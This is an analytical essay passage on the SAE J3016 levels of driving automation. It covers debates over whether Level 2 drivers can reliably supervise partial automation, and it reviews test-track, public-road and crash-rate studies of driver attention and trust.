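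This is the best evidence that ranking automation can predict how people perform. A collision warning analyses information and leaves the action to the driver, but a Level 2 system continuously chooses and carries out actions, which puts it on the side of the boundary where recovery suffers. If the pattern holds on the road, adding steering to cruise control should improve ordinary driving but make emergencies worse. J3016 records the added steering, but a buyer could not learn from it that emergencies might become worse.

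### The special issue of 2018

Researchers debated that evidence in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, an engineer then at North Carolina State University who had helped develop levels of automation, wrote the lead article, and other specialists replied. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he began by acknowledging complaints about the levels, including that they do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and that they address the wrong design question.

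Kaber wanted to fix levels of automation by adding detail. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) later summarised the article's proposal that each level should come with an account of how people respond to it. He used the SAE levels as his example and tried to describe how each division of work would affect the driver's performance, workload and awareness, both in normal driving and when something goes wrong. He disagreed with SAE about Level 3, where he thought the human should do more to monitor the surroundings and the system. If the data could be supplied, his version of the scale would have contained much of what critics find missing from J3016.

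In his reply, Sheridan suggested that a science of dividing work between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective", and that the design of large systems would remain a matter of experience, art and trial and error. He was similarly cautious about his own scale, remarking in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. In his later book, he answered the criticism that the scale gave designers no guidance by saying that he and Verplank had never intended it to.

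He did not want to discard levels, though. In *A Critique of the SAE Conditional Driving Automation Definition*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2018) found SAE's definition of Level 3 incomplete and argued that at least one important level was missing. They proposed two fixes.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, were ready to give up levels. In twenty years of studying operators in realistic simulators of industrial control rooms, they had found that models based on levels predicted little. Kaber had defended levels as "handy" and as the best thing researchers had to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning questioned how handy a model could be if it predicted poorly, and saw no reason to keep one merely because nothing had replaced it.

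Jamieson and Skraaning reported that practitioners had tried levels and dropped them. Several airlines had written policies around a strict hierarchy of automation levels, then revised them after some experience, because pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently and in combinations that can't be ranked from low to high. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone in the room found levels useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson and Skraaning thought it was too early to tell whether SAE's levels would do better.

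Jamieson and Skraaning mainly criticized the meta-analysis. Only four of its 18 studies had used participants other than students, and one of those four used military personnel working outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning compared these four studies with a new experiment they ran, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full simulator with four levels of automated procedures. Routine performance rose with automation in one of the five studies, fell in another and showed no relation to it in the other three. In the new experiment, the operators' awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts.

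The comparison of five studies is a fair challenge to the claim that more automation helps routine work. It offers much less evidence about recovery from failure, which is the side of the trade-off that matters for Level 2. Only one of the studies, on air traffic controllers, reports how well people performed after returning to manual control. It found no effect, but one study isn't enough to settle the question. Defenders of the trade-off have since disputed the methods of the nuclear experiment.

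Jamieson and Skraaning also accepted that the meta-analysis supports useful predictions for simple work. It is hard to say whether driving is simple in this sense. Traffic is far less predictable than a laboratory task, but car owners get almost no training in supervising automation, so they are more like students with a few hours' practice than licensed reactor operators. The laboratory results may therefore apply better to drivers than to control-room operators.

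Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the trade-off model in the same exchange and argued that simplifying some parts of it and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. According to Kaber, Mica Endsley, a specialist in situation awareness who had worked with him on an earlier set of levels, similarly held that levels are useful but should be one variable in a broader model that also covers the interface and how people interact with the automation.

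John Lee, a human factors researcher, thought that fine-tuning the levels would miss the point because they offer only one perspective, "who does what". *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* takes the other perspective, "how to work together", from his article. Lee proposed that designers map the whole network of people, machines and surroundings in which the automation operates, including what each can do and where they compete for resources. For a car, that network would include other road users and other automated cars. He said that levels might not be sufficient for many systems, but he did not call them useless.

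Of the contributors' views, that of Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies automated vehicles, applies most closely to J3016. According to Kaber's summary, she held that levels have no use in design beyond classifying systems. SAE could accept that, since it claims only to offer a classification. J3016 may therefore still serve its stated purpose despite the general case against levels, but designers, regulators and drivers have to look elsewhere to find out whether a person can do the supervising.

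Kaber, who had wanted to save levels, came close to saying so himself. In his 2019 talk he noted that the SAE levels do not address safety issues, and he returned to Bainbridge's concern about loss of practice. He argued that if drivers lose the skill to deal with moderately difficult hazards faster than engineers can automate the response, there will be a period when neither the driver nor the car handles them well.

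## The case that Level 2 assigns a duty without asking whether people can perform it, 2018 to 2021

In March 2018 Walter Huang died when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. Tesla responded that Huang knew Autopilot was not perfect, that the car had warned him several times, and that the crash could only have happened because he was not paying attention to the road. Canellas and Haga begin their 2020 article with this statement. They call it the standard response of Tesla and Uber, whose vehicles had been involved in the six fatal crashes up to then. They reject it, arguing that automation researchers had predicted such crashes and that the levels themselves were partly at fault.

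Their article is a short opinion piece with no data of its own. With its steps spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A Level 2 driver has to watch the automation, judge when it should be on, and take over immediately when it cannot cope.
2. People do this unreliably over long periods unless the design helps them.
3. A system can qualify as Level 2 without giving that help, and without any evidence that drivers can manage.
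4. Carmakers and regulators nevertheless use the level to settle who must watch the road and who is at fault after a crash.

If all four hold, a carmaker can lawfully sell a system that depends on something its drivers cannot reliably do, and then blame them for failing to do it. The text of J3016 alone establishes what drivers must do and that SAE does not require that they get any help doing it. The dispute is over how badly people perform these duties and whether SAE is to blame for how others use its levels.

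### The definition clause by clause

The Level 2 definition in the 2018 edition first requires the driver to perform whatever part of the driving task the system does not. Canellas and Haga call this textbook leftover allocation. They also quote John Lee, who, like Bradshaw and colleagues, said that automation creates new tasks for people as well as removing old ones.

The objection has to be about the kind of work left to the driver, because Level 1 cruise control also leaves the driver whatever the machine does not do. At Level 1, that work includes steering, which requires looking at the road. At Level 2, the remaining work is mostly watching.

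Canellas and Haga start from the old finding that people monitor poorly over long periods. The older experiments support a milder claim, that people miss more signals as time passes but still catch many. Canellas and Haga add that the driver's workload becomes uneven, with long lulls and a sudden spike when something goes wrong. They also expect automation bias, a tendency to accept an automated system's decisions without looking for evidence against them.

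Even the milder claim can matter a great deal. In an invented example, a system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles. A driver who catches 99 percent of them will miss one every 100,000 miles, or about one every eight years at 12,000 miles a year. A driver who catches 90 percent will miss one every ten months. Not every missed error causes a crash, but the example shows that the useful question is how often supervision fails, and the Level 2 definition sets no standard for that.

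The driver must also decide when the system should be on. Canellas and Haga think drivers are unlikely to know when that is, because they cannot see much of what the system depends on. One car can also offer features at different levels in different conditions, so the driver may have to keep track of which duties currently apply. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a vice president of the University of Tsukuba who studies how people and machines share control, similarly argued in a symposium talk, *何のための自動運転？ 誰のための自動運転？* ("Automated driving for what? Automated driving for whom?") (稲垣, 2018), that nobody can supervise a sophisticated system properly without knowing how it works and what its limits are. To illustrate over-trust, he showed an example credited to the US Federal Aviation Administration in 1995, in which a pilot has no idea why the autopilot is doing something but assumes that the autopilot must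 know.

Even a perfectly attentive driver, who can see snow or roadworks, cannot see that the car's camera is about to lose the lane markings. This is the strongest part of the case against the definition, because paying more attention would not solve the problem. The carmaker could solve much of it by having the car check whether it is within its design limits, but J3016 leaves that check optional at Level 2.

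Finally, the driver must perform the entire driving task immediately whenever necessary. Canellas and Haga call this combination of human and machine brittle because the definition does not cover how to support the driver during an emergency takeover. But people driving ordinary cars also have to respond to emergencies immediately, so the critics need to show that automation makes drivers slower or less effective. Canellas and Haga cite no experiments on drivers and rely instead on aviation and general research about automation.

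### The uninstructed teammate

In Canellas and Haga's analogy, you and a teammate have to complete an assignment, and only your teammate has the instructions. You know that your teammate may, without notice, become unable to continue, and that you will then have to finish the job immediately. If the team fails, it is entirely your fault.

The analogy captures how little the driver knows about the system's limits and how one-sided the blame is. It is less fair in that drivers already know how to drive and can dismiss this teammate at any moment by switching the feature off. Canellas and Haga allow for this when they ask at what point it would be easier to do the work alone. A driver who reaches that point and switches the system off is no worse off than before. The danger is greater for a driver who never reaches it because the system has worked for months and constant checking seems pointless.

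### Whether the crashes were foreseeable

Drawing on an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, Canellas and Haga also write that a designer could be liable for an accident if, when it happened, scientists knew of a systematic relationship between that kind of accident and a precaution the designer did not take. They conclude that Huang's crash meets this test.

Canellas and Haga support the claim with nearly 70 years of research and with the history of aviation, where designers often ignored defects until people died, a habit known in the field as "tombstone design". In 1989 an airline industry task force questioned whether as much automation as possible was always appropriate. In 2018 NHTSA published guidance on designing Level 2 and 3 vehicles to suit drivers' limitations. Canellas and Haga also cite a survey of 1,212 owners of vehicles with driver assistance, which raised concern about how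 many were willing to look away from the road or do other things while the system was on.

Given this evidence, a carmaker could hardly claim to be surprised that some Level 2 drivers stop paying attention. But the legal test concerns a particular precaution, and Canellas and Haga do not name one or show that it would have saved Huang. Their summary of the research is also more cautious than their rhetoric. They say the research is a reason not to depend on human supervision "without express consideration" of what the person and the automation can each do and need. A carmaker could reply that it had considered these things and installed warnings as a result. A court would then have to decide whether the warnings were good enough, which is a question more about one car's design than about Level 2.

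Some crashes can be foreseeable even if a system prevents more crashes than it causes. After a fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, Tesla said that drivers using Autopilot were safer than those driving without it. But it limited the claim to attentive drivers who use the system properly and are always prepared to take control. This assumes that people can supervise the system reliably, which the critics doubt.

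### Responsibility without control

Tesla's statement about Huang concerned blame, which is a separate question from whether a driver could have intervened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied what happens when people confuse the two. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

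One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then put the aircraft into a stall and failed to recover, although a standard manoeuvre would have worked. American news coverage focused on their mistakes.

Elish does not deny that the pilots made mistakes, but she points to other causes that received less attention. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, with little practice at flying by hand. Neither pilot at the controls could feel what the other was doing, so for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back.

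According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly for certification as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the autopilot has not malfunctioned by that standard, so only the pilot can have failed. J3016 can produce the same result at Level 2, because SAE does not treat a passing lapse within a feature's design limits as a system failure. If both the car and the driver miss a stopped lorry, the driver may be the only one who has failed to perform the assigned role.

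Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and the Volvo's own automatic braking did not work while it was driving. Within days, the local police chief said Uber would likely not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, whose job was to watch the car and take over in an emergency.

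This crash also shows that it can be misleading to assume human work steadily decreases as the levels rise. A test car can count as Level 4 because of what its maker intends, but until it is ready, someone has to sit in it for hours and watch for rare errors, which is much the same job as a Level 2 driver's.

The Uber case is a less convincing example of misplaced blame. Police said that the safety driver had been streaming a television programme. If so, she could have improved her chances of intervening by watching the road, so she had more control than Elish's definition suggests. Elish accepts that operators are not always blamed. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame fell on the manufacturer because the technicians could not have known that the software had failed. Elish is also writing about public perceptions of fault, not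 legal liability. Calling a driver a moral crumple zone therefore requires some evidence of what the driver could have done.

Assigning responsibility to drivers may make them watch more carefully, because they know they will be liable. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine cannot answer to society in the same way. But a driver who needs two seconds to respond and has only one will crash, even if the manual makes them responsible and a court can convict them afterward.

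### What Koopman would add to Level 2

Koopman's first finding in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (August 2021) is that meeting SAE's Level 2 definition is not enough to make a vehicle safe, and that the vehicle also needs effective driver monitoring.

He called monitoring "effective" if it made sure the driver was paying enough attention. He thought tracking the driver's eyes and facial expressions might achieve this, but said nobody yet had evidence from large numbers of cars on the road. He therefore specified the result without requiring a particular technology.

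This is easier to defend than the claim that people cannot supervise at all. Koopman needs only to show that drivers left to themselves will sometimes stop paying attention and that nothing in Level 2 prevents it. However, the difficulty then lies in satisfying the word "effective" in his finding, and Inagaki had already described how hard that might be. A camera can show where a driver is looking, but it is much harder to tell whether the driver is thinking about the road.

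Inagaki also asked what the car should do if the driver ignores its warnings. It could keep repeating them, perhaps with no effect. It could switch the automation off, but that would hand control to someone who, by the car's own measurements, was not paying attention, and possibly nobody would be driving. SAE International notes in the 2021 edition of J3016 that some Level 2 cars may brake to a full stop if the driver does not show continued supervision. This gives the car another option, but stopping in a fast lane is also risky, and J3016 does not require the feature.

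Monitoring also does not tell drivers what the system can and cannot do. A camera could confirm that a driver was watching the road even if the driver did not know that the car was approaching a situation it could not handle. Inagaki wanted the car's displays and controls to show what the system was doing, what it was about to do, why, and where its abilities ended. He thought a well-designed interface could also serve naturally as driver monitoring. His talk proposed this as a goal but did not test it.

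### The parallel gap at Level 3

J3016 has a similar gap at Level 3, where the driver does not have to watch the road but must take over when the car asks. Inagaki and Sheridan objected in 2018 that the definition relied on the driver responding and did not say what should happen if the driver failed to. In his talk, Inagaki calculated that a car travelling at 120 km/h covers 333 metres in ten seconds. A driver given ten seconds to take over would have to look up, understand the situation and resume control within that distance.

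He and Sheridan compared several forms of the request. In the basic form, which they took from J3016, the car tells the driver to take over within a set time and then switches its automation off, whether or not the driver has responded. Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over in time, *a* the benefit if that happens, and *c* the cost of having nobody in control. The expected value of the basic design is then:

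*pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*

Now suppose that the car keeps control until it detects that the driver has taken over and, if nobody responds, tries to bring itself to a safe stop. If *b* is the benefit of this automatic response, the expected value becomes:

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

The second design is better by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), which is positive whenever there is some chance that the driver will not respond. Inagaki and Sheridan also considered a car that lets the driver refuse the request. It ranks between the other two because the car handles the situation itself if the driver refuses, but is still left uncontrolled if the driver does not respond. The worst design announces the handover and switches off almost immediately.

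The best design, in which the car can ask the driver to take over but keeps driving if the driver does not, did not fit any level in the 2016 edition of J3016. Level 3 required the driver to respond, and Level 4 required the car to manage without the driver's help. The 2014 edition had included this design in Level 4. Inagaki and Sheridan proposed either restoring it as a category between Levels 3 and 4 or redefining Level 3 to include it.

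Their result follows almost directly from their assumptions. A car that can keep itself safe when the driver fails to respond is naturally better than one that can't, but it is hard to build. They also assumed that drivers would be equally likely to respond in either car, although people might respond more slowly if they knew that the car would stop safely without them. The calculation shows that the basic Level 3 design is worse than a more capable alternative, but not that it is worse than Level 2 or ordinary driving.

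SAE's 2021 edition describes a partial answer called a failure mitigation strategy. If the user of a Level 3 feature fails to respond for a prolonged period, the vehicle may come to a controlled stop in its path. Koopman still found it problematic for safety to meet only the Level 3 requirements. The automation does not have to warn the user about every fault, and the user may have to respond to an "evident" vehicle failure without any warning or grace period. He doubted that a driver absorbed in a film would notice everything an engineer considers evident. Even a driver who felt a wheel come off in fast traffic would probably hit another car before regaining control.

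Koopman suggested three ways to make Level 3 safer. A maker could add monitoring that keeps drivers ready even when they have nothing to do, which he expected to be harder than at Level 2. It could limit the feature to conditions where stopping in the lane is acceptably safe, such as slow traffic jams, and ensure the car detects every relevant fault and always stops if nobody takes over. Or it could build a Level 4 system. All three go beyond what the Level 3 definition requires, just as his finding on driver monitoring goes beyond what the Level 2 definition requires.

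### The reply that a taxonomy is not a safety standard

Defenders of J3016 can accept nearly all of this and still deny that the standard is at fault. SAE meant J3016 to be descriptive "rather than normative", and describing a job does not imply that anyone can do it. A dictionary can define a lifeguard as someone who watches swimmers without implying that one lifeguard can watch ten miles of beach, and the beach's owner has to decide how many to hire. By the same reasoning, carmakers have to make supervision workable, and regulators have to check that they do. SAE also states that using its standards is entirely voluntary and that whoever uses one is solely responsible for deciding whether it suits the purpose.

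This reply rebuts the claim that Level 2 is a faulty category, because research on vigilance does not show that any feature belongs at another level. It also fits part of what Canellas and Haga say, since they quote SAE's statement that J3016 imposes no requirements and direct their demands for change mainly at NHTSA. Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, defends the levels differently. He acknowledges problems, including Inagaki and Sheridan's question about an unanswered request, but considers the levels a solid basis and thinks improving them makes more sense than starting again.

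Fernández Llorca's article also shows how easily a reader can treat the levels as more than a classification. He notes that J3016 is not a technical specification but has become a de facto standard that more and more legal frameworks apply. He suggests using the levels to clarify responsibility, with humans fully responsible at Levels 1 and 2, sharing responsibility at Level 3 and having none at Levels 4 and 5. SAE assigns the Level 2 driver certain tasks, but it does not conclude that the driver deserves all the blame if the design makes those tasks unreasonably hard.

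SAE should have expected its levels to be used in law. SAE International's *J3016* (2018), the edition that Canellas and Haga criticised, already listed usefulness to law and public discourse among its guiding principles. SAE also says the levels are meant partly to answer questions of scope in laws and regulations and to provide a framework for technical requirements. It is reasonable to use a classification to decide which vehicles a law covers, but that is different from deciding that a vehicle is safe.

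In practice, though, the scope of a law can determine whether anyone checks a vehicle's safety. Many US states did not formally regulate Level 2 in 2020, so a maker could stay outside their rules for higher levels by declaring that a human would supervise. The driver then became responsible for supervising, although neither SAE, which was only classifying systems, nor those states had examined whether people could do it.

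In its messages to the public, SAE also goes beyond describing the levels and gives drivers instructions. Its chart, reprinted in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), directly addresses the person in the driver's seat and says what that person "must" do. The instruction is sensible, but people who read it may reasonably assume that somebody has checked whether they can follow it.

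The industry has responded by asking for clearer explanations. In a March 2022 letter to SAE, Auto Innovators (2022), an association of carmakers, described persistent confusion among consumers and policymakers about the difference between Level 2 and Levels 3 to 5, especially over the responsibility of the person in the driver's seat. It welcomed SAE's efforts to address this confusion and called for more. Better explanations would help people who believe that a Level 2 car is driving itself, but they would do much less for a driver who understands the duty and still stops noticing hazards after an hour.

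If this reply is right, most of the fault therefore lies not with SAE but with the regulators and carmakers who treat a system's level as enough to establish that it is safe. SAE is less at fault, but it encouraged legislators to use its levels without telling them that it had not assessed whether a person could perform the Level 2 role. It could add that warning without changing any of the six levels. A regulator can go further and require carmakers to produce evidence that ordinary drivers can supervise a system before they sell it as Level 2.

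## What studies of drivers supervising automation found, 2018 to 2026

Researchers had already run experiments on drivers supervising automation when Canellas and Haga wrote in 2020. The most troubling was a Volvo Cars test-track experiment in which drivers hit objects they were looking straight at, some with their hands on the wheel. Studies on public roads had more mixed results, and one found that Tesla drivers had stayed alert.

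### Crashing with eyes on the road

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments with 106 Volvo employees who did not work on driving automation. Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed another car around a rural track at up to 70 km/h. The XC90 ran special software and drove almost faultlessly. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal a stationary balloon car or a full garbage bag in the lane, about three seconds before the participant would reach it. The object had also been visible for a few seconds earlier, as the cars came through a curve.

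In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers that their self-driving car was designed to manage the whole drive, but asked them to supervise it. The car gave no reminders to pay attention. Eleven drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, one of them for almost 40, and another was asleep when the hazard appeared. The car braked by itself this time, and only one driver steered before then. These results are alarming, but what the drivers were told about the car practically encouraged them to relax.

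In the second experiment, sixteen drivers read a two-page manual explaining that the car had limits and that they were responsible for its safety. A message appeared on the instrument panel if they looked away for more than 3.4 seconds, or for most of a 12-second period. This time, no driver looked away for longer than eight seconds. But when the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, six drivers did not intervene. At the end of the drive, the car did not brake for the garbage bag, and five drivers hit it. All five had been looking at the road ahead for the five seconds before they hit it.

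In the third experiment, 16 of 60 drivers crashed even though they had all attended a class about a week earlier, with videos of what a supervising driver should do. The instructor had told them explicitly that the car would not brake for certain obstacles. Half of the 60 drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and the car reminded them if they let go.

| Preparation and rule | Drivers | Crashes |
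|---|---|---|
| Written manual, hands free | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Class, hands free | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Class, hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Total | 76 | 21 (28%) |

With groups this small, a difference of two crashes means little. The hands-on rule might help or hurt somewhat, but it did not solve the problem.

### Waiting for the car to act

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) went back to the videos of these 76 drivers and timed their responses. All but one driver kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. Among the drivers who had taken the class, those with their hands already on the wheel did not steer any earlier than the hands-free group. They steered a median of 1.3 seconds before the object, compared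 with 1.6 seconds for the hands-free group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Crashing was much more closely related to drivers' trust in the car than to their hand position. After the event, the researchers asked participants how far they had trusted the car to handle it. All 21 crashes were among the 46 people who reported high trust, and none were among the 26 who reported low trust. According to an earlier analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95 percent of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise.

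Drivers gave these answers after the crash, so a driver who had just hit a garbage bag may have reported more trust to make sense of what happened. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association rather than a cause. But the timing of the drivers' steering fits their answers. High-trust drivers steered a median of 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, and low-trust drivers 1.9 seconds before. An object in the road looks larger as the car approaches, and a driver who expects the car to respond will wait until it looks larger still before steering.

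Other experiments have found the same kind of delay. Pipkorn and colleagues describe one in which adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, failed without warning. Its users braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to wait. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, cite a 2014 simulator study that is even more directly relevant to the step from Level 1 to Level 2. More drivers failed to respond when the car controlled both steering and speed than when it controlled speed alone. The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues would predict this result, and the participants in this study were driving rather than running a simulated plant.

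These findings complicate Koopman's proposal to add "effective" driver monitoring to Level 2. In the seconds before nine of the crashes, the drivers had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but they had misjudged whose job it was to steer. A camera checking their eyes and a sensor checking their hands would not have detected a problem.

Gaze can still be informative over a longer period. In another analysis of the same drivers, which Pipkorn and colleagues summarise, 70 percent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Staring fixedly at the centre of the road and responding slowly to reminders were also signs of risk. A monitoring system that tracked these habits might have identified many of the drivers who later crashed, but it would also have to avoid flagging too many who didn't.

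A hands-on rule may help with other kinds of failure. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers who ignored visual reminders then had to hold the wheel, and more of them responded successfully when the car drifted out of its lane. Someone holding the wheel may reflexively resist a sudden wrong turn, and has a harder time using a phone. Neither advantage helps much when the car is steering smoothly towards an object.

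The 28 percent figure is not a crash rate for public roads, because the experiments had no other traffic, researchers sat in the car, and the objects were soft. Some of the drivers who hit the bag in the second experiment said that this was a controlled test and that a collision would probably not have been dangerous. Two said they had decided not to intervene. The experiments also had no comparison group driving by hand, so they cannot show how many crashes the automation added. Most participants, 55 of the 76, avoided the object.

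The experiments show that drivers can fail to act even when they have clear instructions, are watching the road and have their hands on the wheel. This is a serious difficulty for a standard that relies on the driver to take over immediately.

### Weeks of use on public roads

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, studied how drivers' behaviour changes as they get used to a car, which half an hour on a test track cannot show. It lent cars to 20 drivers in Massachusetts for four weeks. Ten had a Volvo S90 that could centre itself in its lane and control its speed, and ten had a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control only. Ian Reagan and colleagues reported in 2021 that the Volvo drivers were at first about as attentive with the system on as when driving by hand. After a month with the system, they were more than twice as likely as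 at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

Ten people per car is a small sample, and the two cars differed in more than their automation. The change in the Volvo drivers over the month is stronger evidence, because it comes from comparing each driver with their own earlier behavior. It also resembles the complacency that Wiener and Curry reported among airline pilots.

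IIHS published two further studies in 2024. In one, drivers did other things at the wheel more often when using a Volvo's partial automation than when driving by hand. In the other, 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot used it for about a month. As the weeks passed, fewer of the car's attention warnings escalated, but the drivers spent more time looking away and doing other things between warnings, having learned how much the system allowed. A maker that counted only escalated warnings would wrongly conclude that its drivers were becoming more attentive.

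The main evidence on the other side comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Lex Fridman and colleagues studied Tesla owners driving their own cars. Their 2019 report covered more than 100,000 miles with Autopilot on and nearly 19,000 disengagements. Many of these came in what the researchers called tricky situations, where the driver had to anticipate or deal with something Autopilot might not handle. The researchers concluded that the owners maintained a high degree of "functional vigilance", meaning they noticed such situations and responded in time.

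This is important evidence against the claim that people cannot supervise a Level 2 system. The drivers were owners driving on real roads who had used the system long enough to get bored with it, and they still managed to supervise it.

One likely explanation for the owners' attentiveness is that Autopilot gave them frequent practice at taking over. Tricky disengagements came about once every nine miles, so a driver at motorway speed would have one about every ten minutes and be reminded not to trust the car. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well drivers would supervise a system that needs help once in a thousand miles. Fridman and colleagues did not claim that it would apply to other systems or drivers. If Koopman is right that supervision gets worse as automation gets better, one would expect owners to be attentive with the Autopilot of that period.

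The method may also have missed some lapses. The researchers examined moments when Autopilot disengaged, so their count would not include a driver who daydreamed while nothing happened. In another MIT study, published in 2021, Alberto Morando and colleagues compared where Tesla drivers looked before and after they switched Autopilot off. The drivers tended to look away from the road for longer while it was on. This is compatible with the 2019 finding, since drivers can look away for longer on easy stretches and still look up before hard ones. But looking away for longer leaves them less time to react when a hard stretch comes without warning.

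### What crash rates can show

Insurance data have not shown that Level 2 systems reduce crashes overall, though they could do so despite lapses in supervision. In 2024, IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found no convincing evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars reduced crashes beyond what collision warnings and automatic emergency braking already achieved. IIHS's president, David Harkey, described partial automation as a convenience feature, like power windows or heated seats, rather than a safety feature.

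Carmakers' own figures can look much better. After the Delray Beach crash, Tesla said that attentive drivers were safer with Autopilot than without it, based on a comparison of crash rates. But people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, with or without Autopilot. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, adjusted Tesla's published rates for road type and driver age and found that the apparent advantage largely disappeared.

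The insurance results are also some evidence against strong versions of the criticism. If supervision failed as often on the road as it did on Volvo's test track, one might expect cars with these systems to have noticeably more claims, and the studies did not find that. But claims data generally don't record whether the automation was on at the time, and an owner may use it for only a small share of the miles, so the data could easily fail to show a rise in crashes during those miles.

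These studies cover Volvos, Teslas, Nissans and BMWs from before 2025, so they do not show whether drivers supervise newer, more capable systems better or worse.

### What drivers misunderstood about their role

SAE's levels assume that the person knows which level is active. A driver who believes the car is at Level 3 when it is at Level 2 will stop watching the road, however willing they are to supervise in general. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, examined this problem on a public highway in Gothenburg. Their 16 participants all commuted by car and were used to adaptive cruise control. Each drove for about 45 minutes in a Volvo XC90 that offered manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 3, a researcher hidden in the back seat drove the car (the "Wizard of Oz" technique). The study was published in August 2025, but the drives took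 place in September 2022.

The researchers explained the modes before the drive, much as a dealer might when handing over a new car. Drivers had to hold the wheel at Level 2 but not at Level 3. Five of the 16 still took their hands off the wheel at Level 2 or kept them just beside it. Three held the wheel at Level 3, one of whom reported trying to work out the difference between the two systems.

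It is unclear how many of the five were confused. Kim and colleagues suggest that some may have misunderstood the instructions or mistaken Level 2 for Level 3, while others may have been testing the car. Drivers may also have picked up a habit. After a few minutes of sitting back at Level 3, where this is allowed, a person may keep doing so at Level 2 even while knowing which mode is on. If so, selling both levels in one car could worsen supervision at Level 2. The study's design cannot separate these explanations, but an earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite found that drivers made more mode errors when they alternated between partial and conditional automation than when they used partial automation alone.

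Three participants accidentally switched off Level 2 by touching the brake or pressing the accelerator for too long, and did not understand why it had turned off. Three others were unsure what mode they were in after the car had prompted them to take over from Level 3. At least two of them had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had used earlier, but it went straight to manual driving. A driver who makes that mistake may not steer because they expect the car to do it.

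All of these takeover errors came at the first request, so drivers seem to have learned quickly. There is also no obvious rule that would suit everyone. In a separate survey by Kim and colleagues, drivers preferred the car to return to manual control after a takeover. The dashboard also appeared to matter somewhat. There were four instances of hands-off driving at Level 2 with the display that showed a large picture of hands on a wheel, and seven with the one that showed a small icon. Kim and colleagues think that better displays can reduce such errors but not eliminate them, because the difficulty comes from having several similar modes in one car.

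The study was small, with researchers in the car and an hour or less of driving, and Volvo supported one of its three authors. It shows what kinds of mistakes people make but not how often.

In an earlier study, *Levels of what?* (2021), Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues asked how drivers think about automation levels. In June 2019, 20 people drove a similar Wizard-of-Oz Volvo around the San Francisco Bay Area for about 90 minutes, using a Level 2 system whenever they liked and a Level 4 system in traffic jams. In interviews afterwards, they described the systems in terms of the road and traffic, what the vehicle could do, and what the driver had to do. About half of their statements concerned the driver, including who was in control and how much attention each system demanded, which J3016 leaves open.

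Novakazi and colleagues also cite a 2018 survey of the public in which respondents could tell driver assistance from full automation but had trouble distinguishing the levels between them. In a related interview study that Kim and colleagues describe, a Level 2 system performed so well that participants concluded they were not responsible for the driving. They inferred their duty from the car's behaviour, but a Level 2 driver remains responsible however well the system performs, and better performance makes this mistake more tempting.

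Similar confusion occurs in cars people can buy. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, groups rode together in a Tesla Model X, and eight of them (44 percent) discussed problems with the design of its automation. One driver had just driven a twisty stretch of road believing that Autopilot was on. When the experimenter asked for it to be turned back on, the driver was surprised, then thought they must have turned it off. Passengers may have added to the distraction, but carrying passengers is a normal part of driving.

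Warnings can misinform drivers too. Tesla users interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* complained of warnings to put their hands on the wheel when their hands were already there. Another user said the car braked suddenly from 80 to about 40 miles per hour on a clear day for no apparent reason. That driver stopped using the system for about a month, which Parasuraman and Riley would have called disuse. Interviews cannot show how common such experiences are, but they suggest that stricter monitoring could cause more of the false alarms that teach people to ignore warnings.

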